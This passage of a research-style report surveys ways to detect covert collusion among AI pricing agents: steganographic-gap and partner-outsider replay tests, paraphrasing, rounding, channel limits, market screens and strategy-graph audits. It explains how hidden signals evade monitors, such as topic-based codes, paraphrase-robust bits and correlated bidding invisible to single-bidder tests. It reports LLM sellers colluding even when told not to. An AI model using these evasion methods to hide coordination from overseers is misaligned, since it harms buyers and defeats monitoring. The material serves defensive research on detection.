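The most direct defence is to compare suspect agents' outputs with those of innocent agents. This works well for a narrow output such as the last digit of a bid, where an analyst can estimate the innocent distribution from many examples. It is much harder for free text. Anwar and colleagues point out that building a baseline of innocent text requires already knowing which texts are innocent, which is what the baseline was supposed to reveal. Normal writing also differs between models and training methods, so a baseline from one model may not suit another.

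Anwar and colleagues instead compare what two readers can do with the same text. The receiver is the model suspected of reading the hidden signal, and the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Let I_rec be how much the text improves the receiver's performance on some task, and I_sen how much it improves the sentinel's. The normalised steganographic gap is

Δ_steg = 1 − I_sen ÷ I_rec

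The gap is zero if the receiver and the sentinel benefit equally from the text and 1 if only the receiver benefits. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to use codewords while it tracked a series of coin flips. The model's text improved its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same text improved the accuracy of a sentinel with no knowledge of the codewords by about 4 points, which gives a gap of 0.92. A sentinel trained on half the codewords gained 37 points, which reduced the gap to 0.29.

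The gap depends on which task the auditor chooses. A text might contain no hidden information that helps predict demand but still reveal which customers a rival intends to leave alone, so the auditor needs some idea of what the agents might be signaling to each other. The auditor must also be able to intercept the message, replay it safely to both readers, and see its effect soon afterwards.

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) applies a similar comparison to agents' actions in a market. The auditor takes a message that one seller received, rewords it without changing its meaning, and replays both versions to the seller many times. The auditor then does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model without the seller's private instructions and notes. If the original wording carries a code, the rewording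 should change the seller's actions more than the outsider's.

The size of each reaction is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in how often the agent takes each action. Suppose a partner keeps its price in 90 percent of replays of the original message and lowers it in the rest. After the rewording, it keeps its price in only 40 percent. The distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If the outsider keeps its price in 60 percent of replays before the rewording and 55 percent after, its distance is 0.05, and the difference between the two agents is 0.45. Denamganaï also subtracts the variation between replays of an unchanged message, so that erratic behavior isn't mistaken for coordination.

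Denamganaï ran ten simulated markets in each of five conditions, with DeepSeek V4 Flash playing every buyer and seller. In two of the conditions, a pair of sellers had a secret code. The difference averaged 0.59 when they used the code alone. When the sender also stated an intention openly, it averaged 0.48 if that intention agreed with the code and 0.53 if it didn't. In the three conditions without a code, it was between −0.10 and −0.01, even when sellers announced their intentions openly, because the outsider could understand the announcements too. Monitors that read only the messages did much worse. One given the speaker's messages flagged none of the 50 markets, and one given every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion.

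These results come from sellers that received their code in their instructions and didn't know about the test. If copies of a model worked out a code from their shared training, as in *For Your Eyes Only*, it would be harder to detect, because the outsider is also a copy and might respond to it. Anwar and colleagues found a hint of this problem when they trained GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher. The gap was smaller with sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than with those based on GPT-5, possibly because models from the same family could partly decode the text. An auditor could try outsiders from several families, but would then have to distinguish the effects of knowing the code from ordinary differences between models.

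### Rewording messages

A monitor can also reword every message before delivering it, which may destroy a signal the monitor has not detected. Anderson recounts that American postal censors did this during the Second World War. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient wired back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

Paraphrasing removes much of the information that word choice can carry. Denamganaï cites a 2023 study by Roger and Greenblatt in which paraphrasing limited the schemes they tested to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a ten-kilobyte report (roughly 1,700 words) could still carry 30 bits, enough to single out one option from a billion. Signals adapted to a paraphraser can also survive it. According to Denamganaï, Mathew and colleagues trained models to send a single bit through text that a paraphraser would rewrite,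 and the receivers recovered it more than 90 percent of the time on a set of mathematics problems.

A faithful paraphrase cannot remove a signal that depends on what the message is about. Motwani and colleagues give the example of an agent that signals by choosing to talk about either birds or horses. A paraphraser may replace "eagle" with "sparrow", but it won't change the topic from birds to horses. Denamganaï's test also misses such signals, since both versions of a message keep the same meaning. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that signals carried by patterns of reasoning survived ordinary paraphrasing better than signals carried by keywords, though a paraphraser with information about the strategy blocked much of the signal.

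A paraphraser can be trained to make hidden content readable instead of deleting it. Anwar and colleagues rewarded one for reducing the gap between how useful a text was to the receiver and how useful it was to the sentinel, and penalised it when its rewording changed the receiver's answers. On the coin task, it nearly eliminated the gap by making the text more useful to the sentinel while keeping it useful to the receiver. A monitor could then read the hidden content as well as disrupt the code. But this result comes from a small set of codewords, and the training required a receiver known to use them.

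Rewording is less reliable as a test for hidden signals. If agents perform worse after a paraphrase, the paraphrase may have removed a code or only lost some useful detail. If their performance doesn't change, a code may have survived the rewording.

### Rounding and delaying actions

Numbers and timing can carry signals too, and a monitor can limit this by making both less precise. Wartime censors shifted the hands of watches sent through the post, in case their positions meant something. American spectrum auctions restricted bidders to a fixed list of bids, which removed the spare digits they had used to signal. A bid that can take any of 10,000 values can carry up to 13.3 bits (log₂ 10,000), and rounding it to one of 100 values halves this to 6.6. An agent that can act in any second of a minute can send up to 5.9 bits by choosing when to act, but none if the system releases all actions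 at the end of the minute.

Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, proposes a checkpoint that enforces such rules before any message reaches another agent. It puts data fields in a standard order, fixes the precision of numbers, standardises requests to outside tools, and rejects messages that don't fit. These steps leave open the choices that the task itself requires. Tailor proves that if the sender may pick any of M acceptable actions, its choice can still carry log₂ M bits, even when the format is standardised. The remedy is a public rule for breaking ties, such as one based on random numbers that the sender can't control. An agent choosing among eight equally good suppliers would then have to take the one the rule selected.

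In Tailor's strictest tests, decoders trained to recover hidden information from the messages did no better than guessing. More information leaked under looser conditions, mainly in planning tasks and tasks with outside tools, where agents had more options. A stronger decoder might also recover information that these missed. The full version of the checkpoint, which requires a cryptographic proof for each message, took a median of 27.5 seconds per turn. That delay might be tolerable for a shop that changes its prices hourly, but not for a trading program.

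A monitor can't always remove a hidden signal without damaging the output. Anderson notes that if the hidden part can be separated from the rest, and the monitor understands the output at least as well as the sender does, the monitor can replace that part with noise. If the sender scatters the signal in places that only the receiver knows, the monitor has to add noise everywhere. It can add only as much as legitimate users will tolerate, which reduces the rate at which hidden information gets through but doesn't stop it.

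Rounding can also help agents coordinate, because fewer possible prices mean fewer candidates for a focal point. Sellers that watch each other's posted prices can still punish a cut if it is large enough to show after rounding.

### Why a few bits can matter

If a monitor can't remove a hidden channel, it can try to limit the channel's capacity. This advice goes back to a 1973 note by the computer scientist Butler Lampson. In his example, a customer gives confidential data to a service program, which sends a bill to the program's owner. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. Lampson suggested removing such channels where possible and otherwise limiting their capacity as much as possible while keeping the system useful. If each bill can carry at most one bit, 100 bills can leak at most 100 bits.

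Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, accepts this limit on information but argues that it doesn't limit harm when the sender and receiver can reason strategically. There is no reason to expect an ordinary program to leak the most damaging part of the data, but a strategic agent can work out which fact matters most, such as whether a customer is likely to default on a loan, and use its one bit to convey it. The receiver has to know which fact the bit refers to, but the two agents may not need to discuss this if one fact stands out to both as the most useful and so can serve as a focal point.

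The same reasoning applies to the market with four sellers, who don't need to exchange their costs or forecasts to collude. If they already regard 1.33 and 2.05 as the two obvious prices, one bit is enough to tell them when to move from the first to the second. Each seller's profit per period would then rise from 0.0815 to 0.2011 while they kept the higher price. Limiting each message to one bit would not prevent this.

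Schroeder de Witt identifies three situations in which limiting a channel's capacity does limit harm. The sender may not be strategic, the agents may lack the shared understanding needed to single out a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity may be too small to convey even the most harmful fact available. The third situation is realistic when the damage requires many bits. For example, a thief who needs a 256-bit cryptographic key gains little from one bit of it. But if the harmful fact is the answer to a yes-or-no question, one bit is enough to convey it, so the monitor would have to close the channel almost completely.

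The argument is theoretical and concerns the worst case. It assumes that the agents can send their bit reliably and agree on what it means, which most of the models in *For Your Eyes Only* failed to do even when the rules of the game told them what to communicate. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results make this failure a weak safeguard. Schroeder de Witt therefore recommends changing the agents' incentives and limiting the damage they can do, so that they gain less from any signal that gets through.

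## Detection from prices and other market data

A competition authority usually starts with much less information than the monitors just described. It can't replay messages or read the sellers' notes, and may see only the prices that buyers see. Economists have used such data to study whether pricing software already raises prices in real markets.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public database. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study pricing software that learns from past prices and sales. According to trade publications, the software became widely available to German stations in 2017.

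No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, explain the method in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team tracked four markers at each station: how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals' price changes, and how strongly it reacted to changes in the oil price and in the local weather. For each marker, they used a statistical test to find the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They classed a station as an adopter if these weeks fell within four weeks of each other for at least two markers, and about 20 percent of stations qualified.

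Every station has a sharpest break, even if its behaviour never changed, so some stations would meet this rule by chance. But chance would not explain why most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, just as the software was reaching the market.

The researchers also had to establish causation, because a station with a good manager might both adopt early and earn higher margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price). They used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrumental variable, a factor that makes adoption more likely but should not affect margins in any other way. A brand's headquarters may help pay for new technology, and its decision shouldn't depend on the manager of one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. The reasoning would fail if brands changed their pricing policies when they introduced the software.

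Higher margins could also come from better forecasts of demand, with no loss of competition. To test this, the researchers compared stations with and without local rivals, and found a much larger effect on margins where there were rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station adopted the software, by almost 40 percent relative to markets where none did. A tool that only improved forecasts should have helped a lone adopter too, so this result is the best evidence that the software weakened competition.

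The size of the effect depends on how the researchers identify adopters. In a draft of the same paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three markers instead of four. They classed 30 percent of stations as adopters and found an average margin increase of 9 percent. For two-station markets where both adopted, the estimated margin increase was 28 percent in Assad's 2020 working paper and 38 percent in the 2021 draft. No version found an increase where only one of the two stations adopted.

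The 2021 draft also reports that margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, as would be expected if the algorithms needed time to learn. Stations in these markets became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut by cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow an increase. Clark and Ershov compare this with punishment and with a policy of matching lower prices, and price data can't distinguish between the two. Price data also can't show whether neighbouring stations bought the same program, in which case a single vendor might have been setting both prices.

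### Repricing rules in online shops

Most automated online sellers use a repricer, a simple fixed rule that sets a seller's price from a rival's price, for example by going one cent lower. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) examined hourly prices for over-the-counter drugs at large online retailers. They found that some retailers could change their prices more often than others and respond to rivals automatically. In their model, such rules raise prices even though every firm is competing.

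The effect appears with the two sellers described earlier, who have no costs and each sell 12 − 3p + p′ units, where p is a seller's own price and p′ its rival's. The Nash price is 2.40 and the monopoly price is 3.00. Suppose the second seller's software always charges 2 + p/6, the most profitable response to the first seller's price p. The first seller reprices less often and knows that the software will react. If it raises its price, the software will raise its own by a sixth as much, so the first seller expects to sell 14 − (17/6)p units and charges 2.47. The software then charges 2.41. Both prices are above the Nash price, although neither seller has given up any profit to keep them there. If the software matched the first seller's price exactly, the first seller would expect to sell 12 − 2p units and would charge the monopoly price.

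Brown and MacKay's result means that high prices and quick reactions, even together, are not enough to show collusion. Leon Musolff found behaviour in online marketplace data that is harder to explain as ordinary competition. Automated repricing lowered prices at first, but many sellers also used "resetting" rules, which raise the price at a fixed time, such as during the night, so that rivals' software will raise its prices too. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) cites both studies as evidence that repricers can raise prices. An analyst can see resets in hourly data and check whether rivals follow, but can't tell from prices whether the seller designed the rule to encourage rivals to raise their prices or copied a template that happened to sell well.

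Such templates affected prices in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), where people built pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones. Each rule then competed with another participant's for 50 periods, with the cheaper seller making the sale. Most of the tested design features, including a warning about price wars, raised prices, and average prices were highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule. When language models built the rules instead, models with reasoning reached higher prices than people did, while models without it reached low prices.

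The increases came mostly from higher starting prices and more lenient rules. The average price stayed roughly constant within a game, so an investigator looking for the moment when prices began to climb would not have found one.

### Apartment rents in the United States

Unlike the petrol researchers, Calder-Wang and Kim knew which landlords used which pricing program. They collected this information by hand from press releases, archived surveys and social media profiles, and combined it with rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used pricing software, nearly all of it either RealPage's YieldStar or Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017.

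The rent-setting software could affect rents by helping landlords respond to the market faster, or by recommending the rents that would maximise their joint profit. In a recession, a landlord who responds faster will cut rents sooner and fill more apartments. Between 2008 and 2010, landlords who used the software did both, compared with landlords of similar buildings nearby, so part of its effect came from faster responses rather than coordination. During the recovery, they charged more and had more empty apartments than other landlords. Both explanations predict this, so the recovery data can't distinguish between them.

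Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods where different shares of the buildings used the same pricing program. As that share rose, rents rose and occupancy fell. The two should have moved in the same direction if the program only helped landlords respond faster to market conditions. Strong local demand can't easily explain the result, because it would have filled the buildings. Higher local costs could explain it, since they would also raise rents and drive tenants away.

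To account for costs, the researchers estimated renters' demand in ten cities and ran a conduct test. For example, suppose an analyst of the four-seller market introduced earlier knows the demand formula and sees all four sellers charging 2.05, but does not know their costs. That price is consistent with two explanations. If each seller maximises its own profit, its markup should be 0.31, which implies a cost of about 1.75. If the sellers maximise their joint profit, the markup should be 1.05, which implies a cost of 1.00.

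The analyst then needs a variable that changes markups but not costs, such as the number of similar products competing nearby. The costs implied by a correct assumption about how sellers set prices will be unrelated to that variable, while a wrong assumption will make a building's running costs appear to change whenever a similar building opens nearby.

For 2009 to 2017, this test favoured joint profit maximisation over competition among users of the same program. The test statistic was 2.93 for RealPage's users and 2.67 for LRO's, where anything above 1.96 is significant. The test was inconclusive for coordination between the two groups, and for full coordination among all users after the merger. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint maximisation raised rents for apartments priced by the software by an average of $25 a month, or roughly $105 million a month across about 4.2 million apartments.

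This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of rents, but it shows a markup, not how the markup arose. Calder-Wang and Kim write that they did not detect any "act" of coordination, and they list several ways the markup could arise. One is software that ignores competitors when it fits a demand curve, the kind Baek and colleagues studied. In Baek and colleagues' Boston simulations, which used Calder-Wang and Kim's demand estimates, this software raised rents. The test also assumes that landlords set rents one period at a time.

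Rents could also change because a vendor pools its customers' data, since each landlord then learns more about demand and may charge a different rent while still competing. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) propose to find every cost level that could justify the observed rents under any information the landlords might have had. Rents that no such cost can justify would have to come from something like the threat of punishment.

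A small markup doesn't show that coordination was slight. PYMNTS reports an argument by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol that a nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival. Landlords of nearly full buildings therefore compete only weakly and gain little by coordinating. In such a market, even complete coordination might move prices too little for a screen to detect.

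### Screening for high, steady or suddenly different prices

Studies like these take years, so an authority that watches thousands of markets needs quicker checks to decide where to look. The most obvious check is whether prices are too high, which requires a competitive benchmark. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) calculates this benchmark for simulated power markets as the price that would result if every generator bid its true cost. The study applies this and other indicators to 18 scenarios and uses the results only to choose the scenarios in which to test the agents' behaviour directly.

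Outside a simulation, the analyst has to estimate costs, and an error in the estimate looks like a markup. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) points out that changes in demand or remaining capacity can also move prices in ways that resemble strategy. For example, an airline's fares rise as its seats run out, whether or not it is competing.

Some price tests work without cost data by assuming a lot about the software. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes one for two Q-learning sellers. The test is meant to determine whether each seller's learning settings are the best reply to the other's, or whether the firms in effect colluded in choosing them. It first uses a standard statistical test to check whether the two sellers' prices differ. If both price records are noisy and look alike, it then checks whether the average price is near the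 bottom of the price range, and treats a high average as evidence of collusion. To use the test, an investigator would have to know that both sellers use Q-learning, which few firms seem to do.

Unusually steady prices are another warning sign, because competing sellers should pass on changes in cost. In the four-seller market, a rise of 0.20 in every seller's costs raises the Nash price by the same amount but the monopoly price by only 0.05, from 2.05 to 2.11 after rounding. So even a perfectly run cartel's prices would move only about a quarter as much as competitors' prices. Sellers who coordinate tacitly have a further reason to keep a high price unchanged, since a rival might mistake a change for an attempt to undercut.

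How much of a cost change a cartel passes on to buyers depends on the shape of demand, and prices are often steady only because costs are. The variance screen, which treats unusually steady prices as a sign of collusion, also looks unreliable for algorithms. Some of Calvano and colleagues' colluding sellers cycled through several prices, and Lee's four GPT sellers charged high prices that never stabilized.

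A structural-break screen looks for a date on which pricing changed. It compares a market with its own past, so it needs no outside benchmark, but many things besides collusion can cause a break, including a new tax, a new competitor or better software. If sellers use collusive software from the day a market opens, there is no competitive past to compare with. A break can also mark the start of coordination without a change in technology. Tveito (2019), in *Coordination and price leadership in an unregulated environment*, studied a shift in how Norwegian petrol stations timed their price increases, led by the country's largest chain, and found that the chains used price leadership both to agree on higher margins and to sustain them.

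Data other than prices can help detect collusion. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) examines two known cases in Italy, in Brindisi and Campania. In the Brindisi case, the number of offers that generators submitted dropped visibly while they were colluding, and in every dataset the distributions for collusive and other periods differed significantly. The number of accepted offers also differed within each case. But when the researchers pooled the two cases, the difference was no longer significant in one of their two tests, possibly because the typical number varied so much between the two places. The researchers also knew in advance which periods were collusive, and a significant difference between labelled periods is little help in estimating how often the same measure would flag an innocent market.

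### Correlation that costs and demand can't explain

A correlation screen compares sellers with each other. The analyst predicts each bid or price from public information, such as fuel prices and the size of each job. The residual is the difference between the actual bid or price and the prediction. If two competitors receive no common information beyond what the analyst has included, their residuals should be unrelated.

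In 2003, Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye proposed two tests for collusion in auctions where construction firms submit sealed bids for public contracts. The first is conditional independence, which means that once the analyst has accounted for public facts about costs, such as each firm's distance from the site, the unexplained part of one firm's bid should not help predict another's. The second is exchangeability, which means that a firm should respond to a rival's costs in the same way whichever rival has them. If firm A bids 3 percent less when firm C is close to the site, but bids the same whether or not firm B is close, A may not be treating B as a competitor.

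A cartel can pass both tests. If every member bids exactly 10 percent more than it would have under competition, the bids stay independent and exchangeable, and only a test of the price level could reveal the overcharge. Innocent firms can also fail the independence test. For example, two contractors who buy from the same quarry will have correlated residuals if the analyst doesn't know about the quarry.

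Chassang, Kawai and colleagues published a more robust approach in 2022, which requires no estimate of costs and no assumption about what each bidder knew. Suppose a firm has won 30 contracts, each with a bid of 100, and the next lowest bid was always at least 103. Had it bid 102, it would still have won all 30 and earned 2 more on each, whatever its costs were, so a competing firm should in time have raised its bids. A gap like this makes sense if the losing firms were deliberately keeping their bids safely above the agreed winner's.

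One wide gap can be due to chance, so the method needs averages over many auctions. It shows that bidding was not competitive, but it does not show that bidding was collusive, because an algorithm that stopped experimenting too early might also miss this profit.

### Coordination that leaves each bidder's record unchanged

Bidders can coordinate without changing anything in their individual records. For example, in an auction where the highest bid wins, two bidders might each bid high in half the rounds and low in the other half. The table shows three ways their bids could be paired across rounds.

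| | Both high | Only A high | Only B high | Both low | Seller receives a high bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Exactly one high | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Always the same | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

If a fresh coin toss decides each round, A's record is a random series of highs and lows in all three rows, and so is B's. An analyst who studies only A's record can't tell the rows apart, however long the record is. Comparing the two records reveals the pattern quickly. If the bidders choose independently, the chance that exactly one of them is high in each of ten rounds is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001.

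Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, turn this into a general result. They split each bid into a part that public information predicts and an unexplained part. In each round, every member of the group combines a shared random number z with a private one e, as

√ρ × z + √(1 − ρ) × e

and converts the result into the unexplained part of its bid. Both numbers come from the same bell curve, and the weights ensure that the combination always has that same bell curve. The value of ρ controls how closely the members move together, from 0 for independent bids to 1 for full coupling. The members don't need to exchange messages during the auctions. Each can compute z from a secret key and the public details of the round, or the bidders may run the same language model, which reacts to those details in similar ways.

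A conspirator's whole history, taken alone, has exactly the same distribution as an innocent bidder's, so any test of that history flags both equally often. A test with a 5 percent false-positive rate will catch 5 percent of the conspirators, whatever the value of ρ or the amount of data. The same logic applies in Cachin's theorem on perfect steganography, except that here the bidders' joint record still reveals the connection. In simulations, six statistics computed from one bidder's residuals had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55, while the detection rate of a test on pairs of bidders approached 100 percent as the data grew.

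Bidders could hide their coordination by using the "exactly one high" pattern, but this would cost them money because the seller would always receive a high bid, as the table shows. Bidders profit by bidding low at the same time, as in the last row. For two bidders whose bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Xu and colleagues give an average winning bid of 0.75 if the bids move in opposite directions, 0.67 if they are independent, and 0.50 if they move together.

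The result covers only tests that use one bidder's history, but the winning bid depends on everyone's bids. A seller who knew that competition should produce an average winning bid of 0.67 could notice an average of 0.50. The tests of Bajari and Ye and of Chassang and colleagues also compare bidders, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the tests of Chassang and colleagues can detect non-competitive bidding. Most of the collusion in the earlier pricing experiments raised each seller's own prices, so the result doesn't rule out detecting it with a test of price levels.

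The scheme also has weaknesses as a conspiracy. When outsiders take part, members who bid low together win less often. In Xu and colleagues' simulations the group still gained as long as the outsiders' bids had unexplained variation of their own, but it could lose against an outsider who always bid the same amount. Each member could also earn more by departing from the scheme. With full coupling, a member does best by moving its bid only half as far with the shared number as the scheme requires. If the members kept adjusting to each other, the shared part would halve each time until they were competing again. Agents that learn from their profits might therefore abandon the scheme. (Xu and colleagues argue that audits based on regret could still miss it, under narrower conditions.)

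To test whether shared models produce such coupling by accident, the researchers had 20 language models from 19 developers bid in a simulated auction, each under three prompts. After they removed everything that the details of each order could predict, two copies of the same model with different prompts still had an average residual correlation of 0.053, compared with 0.0001 for two different models. The correlation fell as the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's outputs are, and had disappeared by 1.0.

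The average correlation of 0.053 is real but very small. The sampling error for a single pair over the experiment's 200 rounds is about 0.07, so an investigator watching two particular agents would probably not have detected it. Average correlations by developer ranged from −0.05 to 0.17, and only one was negative.

### When innocent bidders are correlated too

Bidders who respond independently to a public schedule can produce the same joint record as bidders who coordinate, so comparing their bids is not enough to detect coordination. Suppose an auctioneer publishes a schedule showing whether each lot will be at its northern or southern warehouse, and the locations follow no regular order. Bidder A keeps its trucks in the north and bids high for northern lots, and B does the reverse. Exactly one of them bids high in every round, even though neither considers what the other will do.

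An analyst who knows about the schedule can compare northern lots only with one another. In those lots A is always high and B always low, so there is no coincidence to explain. Without knowing about the schedule, an analyst sees a pattern that had a 0.001 chance of arising from independent choices, and suspects a conspiracy. The low probability rules out independent choices, but a shared cause such as the schedule could still explain the pattern.

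Finding the schedule does not rule out collusion, because conspirators could use it as their signal. To distinguish collusion from independent bidding, an investigator would need to know whether each bidder has its own reason to care where a lot is, as A does because of its trucks. If A had no trucks and no other stake in the location, its consistent choice of northern lots would need another explanation.

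Xu and colleagues measured how common innocent correlation is in a real auction, where firms called builders assemble batches of transactions and bid to have them added to the Ethereum blockchain. The data covered 77,684 bids by 39 builders over 24 days. To flag no more than 5 percent of the builder pairs presumed innocent, a screen would need a residual correlation threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on which pairs the researchers excluded because they probably shared an operator or equipment.

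More data barely lowered the screen's threshold. For 55 pairs with long shared records, the researchers compared the top 5 percent of correlations with what shuffled data would produce. As they increased the number of rounds from 100 to 3,000, the shuffled figure fell from 0.15 to 0.03, because chance matters less in a longer record, but the real figure fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. According to the researchers, five colluding builders who stayed just under the threshold could take between 4.6 and 10.6 percent of the sellers' revenue. The higher figure corresponds to a threshold of 0.91, before the researchers screened out pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time.

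Part of the correlation arises because one operator may lawfully bid under several names. The most suspicious pairs, with correlations of up to 0.99 and almost no attempts to outbid each other, each belonged to a single operator. But the researchers could not confirm that the remaining pairs were not colluding. If some were, the threshold is too high, and a screen calibrated on those pairs would classify their collusion as normal. The builders also weren't language models, so the experiment with models and the auction data support different parts of the argument.

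Xu and colleagues suggest that authorities should count how many independent decision-makers a market has. They used the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for many small firms. They measured market share by how often a bidder led the auction. The index was 0.07 when they counted 40 bidding names separately and 0.23 after they grouped the names into 23 known operators. The grouping makes the market look far more concentrated, and authorities can do it without accusing anyone of conspiracy.

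Correlation can help identify names that share an operator. It ranked pairs with a common operator above other pairs with an AUROC of 0.95, but the known pairs came from only six operators, so the true figure could be as low as 0.75. Using correlation without ownership records also produced serious errors. At one setting, it split one operator's five names across groups and merged two separately labeled operators that together had made 17.5 percent of the leading bids.

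## Testing the pricing algorithm itself

An investigator who can examine a seller's software doesn't have to infer its strategy from prices alone. Courts can't observe a manager's strategy, so they look for evidence that managers talked to each other, but a program's strategy can in principle be inspected. Harrington therefore proposes banning autonomous pricing algorithms that keep prices high by rewarding and punishing rivals, while leaving firms free to charge any price.

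An authority could learn the algorithm's strategy by reading its code or by feeding it test inputs and recording the prices it returns. Harrington considered both. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, added a third option, analysing logs that the algorithm keeps while in use.

### Reading the code

Inspecting code is most informative when the algorithm is simple. An inspector with a Q-table from Calvano and colleagues' experiment could write down the seller's response to every pair of prices. A neural network's strategy is spread over a huge number of parameters, and reading them reveals little about how the network would respond to a price cut. Hartline and colleagues add that expert review is expensive and could expose trade secrets.

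No general procedure can read an arbitrary program and decide whether it will ever punish a rival, for the same reason that none can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring sellers to supply a machine-checkable proof that their algorithm meets a formal specification, an option listed in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025). That might work for a pricing rule that never uses rivals' prices. For more flexible rules, someone would first have to define punishment precisely enough to distinguish it from ordinary competition, in which sellers also lower their prices when rivals do.

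### Testing responses

Harrington expected that, for most learning algorithms, running the algorithm on test inputs would be more useful than reading its code. The tester holds cost and demand fixed, changes only the rivals' past prices, and repeats this for a representative sample of market conditions. The forced price cuts described earlier are a test of this kind. Because the algorithm keeps learning, the version under test may differ from the one that set the suspicious prices.

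Hartline and colleagues object that testers can try only a tiny share of the inputs a real pricing algorithm might receive, and that it may collude on the untried ones. A firm could even design its algorithm to do this, much as Volkswagen designed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run cleaner during them. The objection is much stronger against a clean result than against a bad one, because punishment found on the tested inputs remains a valid finding whatever the algorithm does on the others.

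*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) nonetheless favours behavioural tests for language models. In its experiments, sellers running on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 tended towards tacit collusion even when told not to, so the paper calls for certifying such agents by how they behave in representative situations before they make market decisions. Choosing those situations is hard because a model's behaviour can depend heavily on its rivals, as Lee found.

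### Mapping every response

When an algorithm's inputs are few enough, an auditor can try them all. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* does this for pairs of sellers that respond only to last period's prices. The auditor stops both algorithms from learning, records the price each would charge after every possible pair of prices, and draws an arrow from each pair to the pair that would follow it. Following the arrows from any starting point eventually leads to a loop, which may be a single pair of prices that repeats forever.

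If each seller can charge a low, middle or high price, there are nine possible pairs of prices. If both sellers always compete, the arrows from all nine pairs point to low-low. Now suppose that both sellers instead keep charging the high price once they have both charged it. After any other pair except low-low, they both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high price. Low-low is now a punishment, and every path that starts anywhere other than high-high includes it. Only two arrows point to high-high, one from low-low and one from high-high itself.

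The researchers turned this difference into measures that use only the shape of the graph. Maximum betweenness is the largest number of starting points whose path to the loop passes through any one pair outside it. The table gives this and four other measures for the two examples, then their correlations with Δ in three sets of sellers.

| Measure | Competing sellers | Colluding sellers | Correlation: all equilibria | Correlation: Q-learning | Correlation: rematched |
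|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | 1 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Arrows entering the loop | 9 | 2 | −0.83 | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| Average steps to the loop | 0.89 | 1.67 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Share of pairs leading to the main loop | 100% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Number of separate loops | 1 | 1 | −0.75 | −0.13 | −0.48 |

The first set contains all 101 Nash equilibria of the three-price game. The second contains 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers with 15 prices each and discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. The third combines 500 pairs trained with a discount factor of 0.95 and 500 pairs made by matching sellers from different training runs, which broke up most of the collusion. Betweenness and the number of arrows entering the loop did well in all three sets. Among the sellers trained at 0.95 with a Δ above 0.8, the median betweenness was 223 out of a maximum of 224, so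 a single punishment state lay on nearly every path back to the high price.

The auditor can run this test without cost data, demand estimates or price history, which is a large advantage over the market screens. But the graph reveals collusion only when prices return to a high level after a punishment. If sellers punish a price cut by competing forever, the high price sits in its own small loop, and nearly every other starting point leads to the competitive loop. Of the 28 equilibria that the researchers classed as competitive, 27 had a hidden collusive loop of this kind. Learning algorithms rarely arrive at this strategy, but a programmer who knew about the test could choose it on purpose.

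A bottleneck in the graph can also have an innocent cause, such as an operational constraint or the algorithm's arbitrary responses to prices that rarely came up in training. The researchers offer no threshold that holds across markets, and they recommend the measures as a screen to help an authority decide where to look more closely.

The number of questions also grows very quickly. Four sellers with 15 prices and a one-period memory have 50,625 possible states, and with a two-period memory they have about 2.6 billion. Two language models that see the last 20 periods, as Lee's sellers did, have around 10⁴⁷. An auditor would have to test a sample of the states and could easily miss the punishment.

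### An audit based on regret

The logs proposed by Hartline and colleagues avoid the problem of untested inputs, because they record how the algorithm behaved in the market itself. The audit rests on the idea that a seller isn't colluding if it charges roughly the most profitable price given what its rivals charge. A colluding seller passes up a cut that would pay immediately, and the auditor tries to measure that forgone profit. There are four steps:

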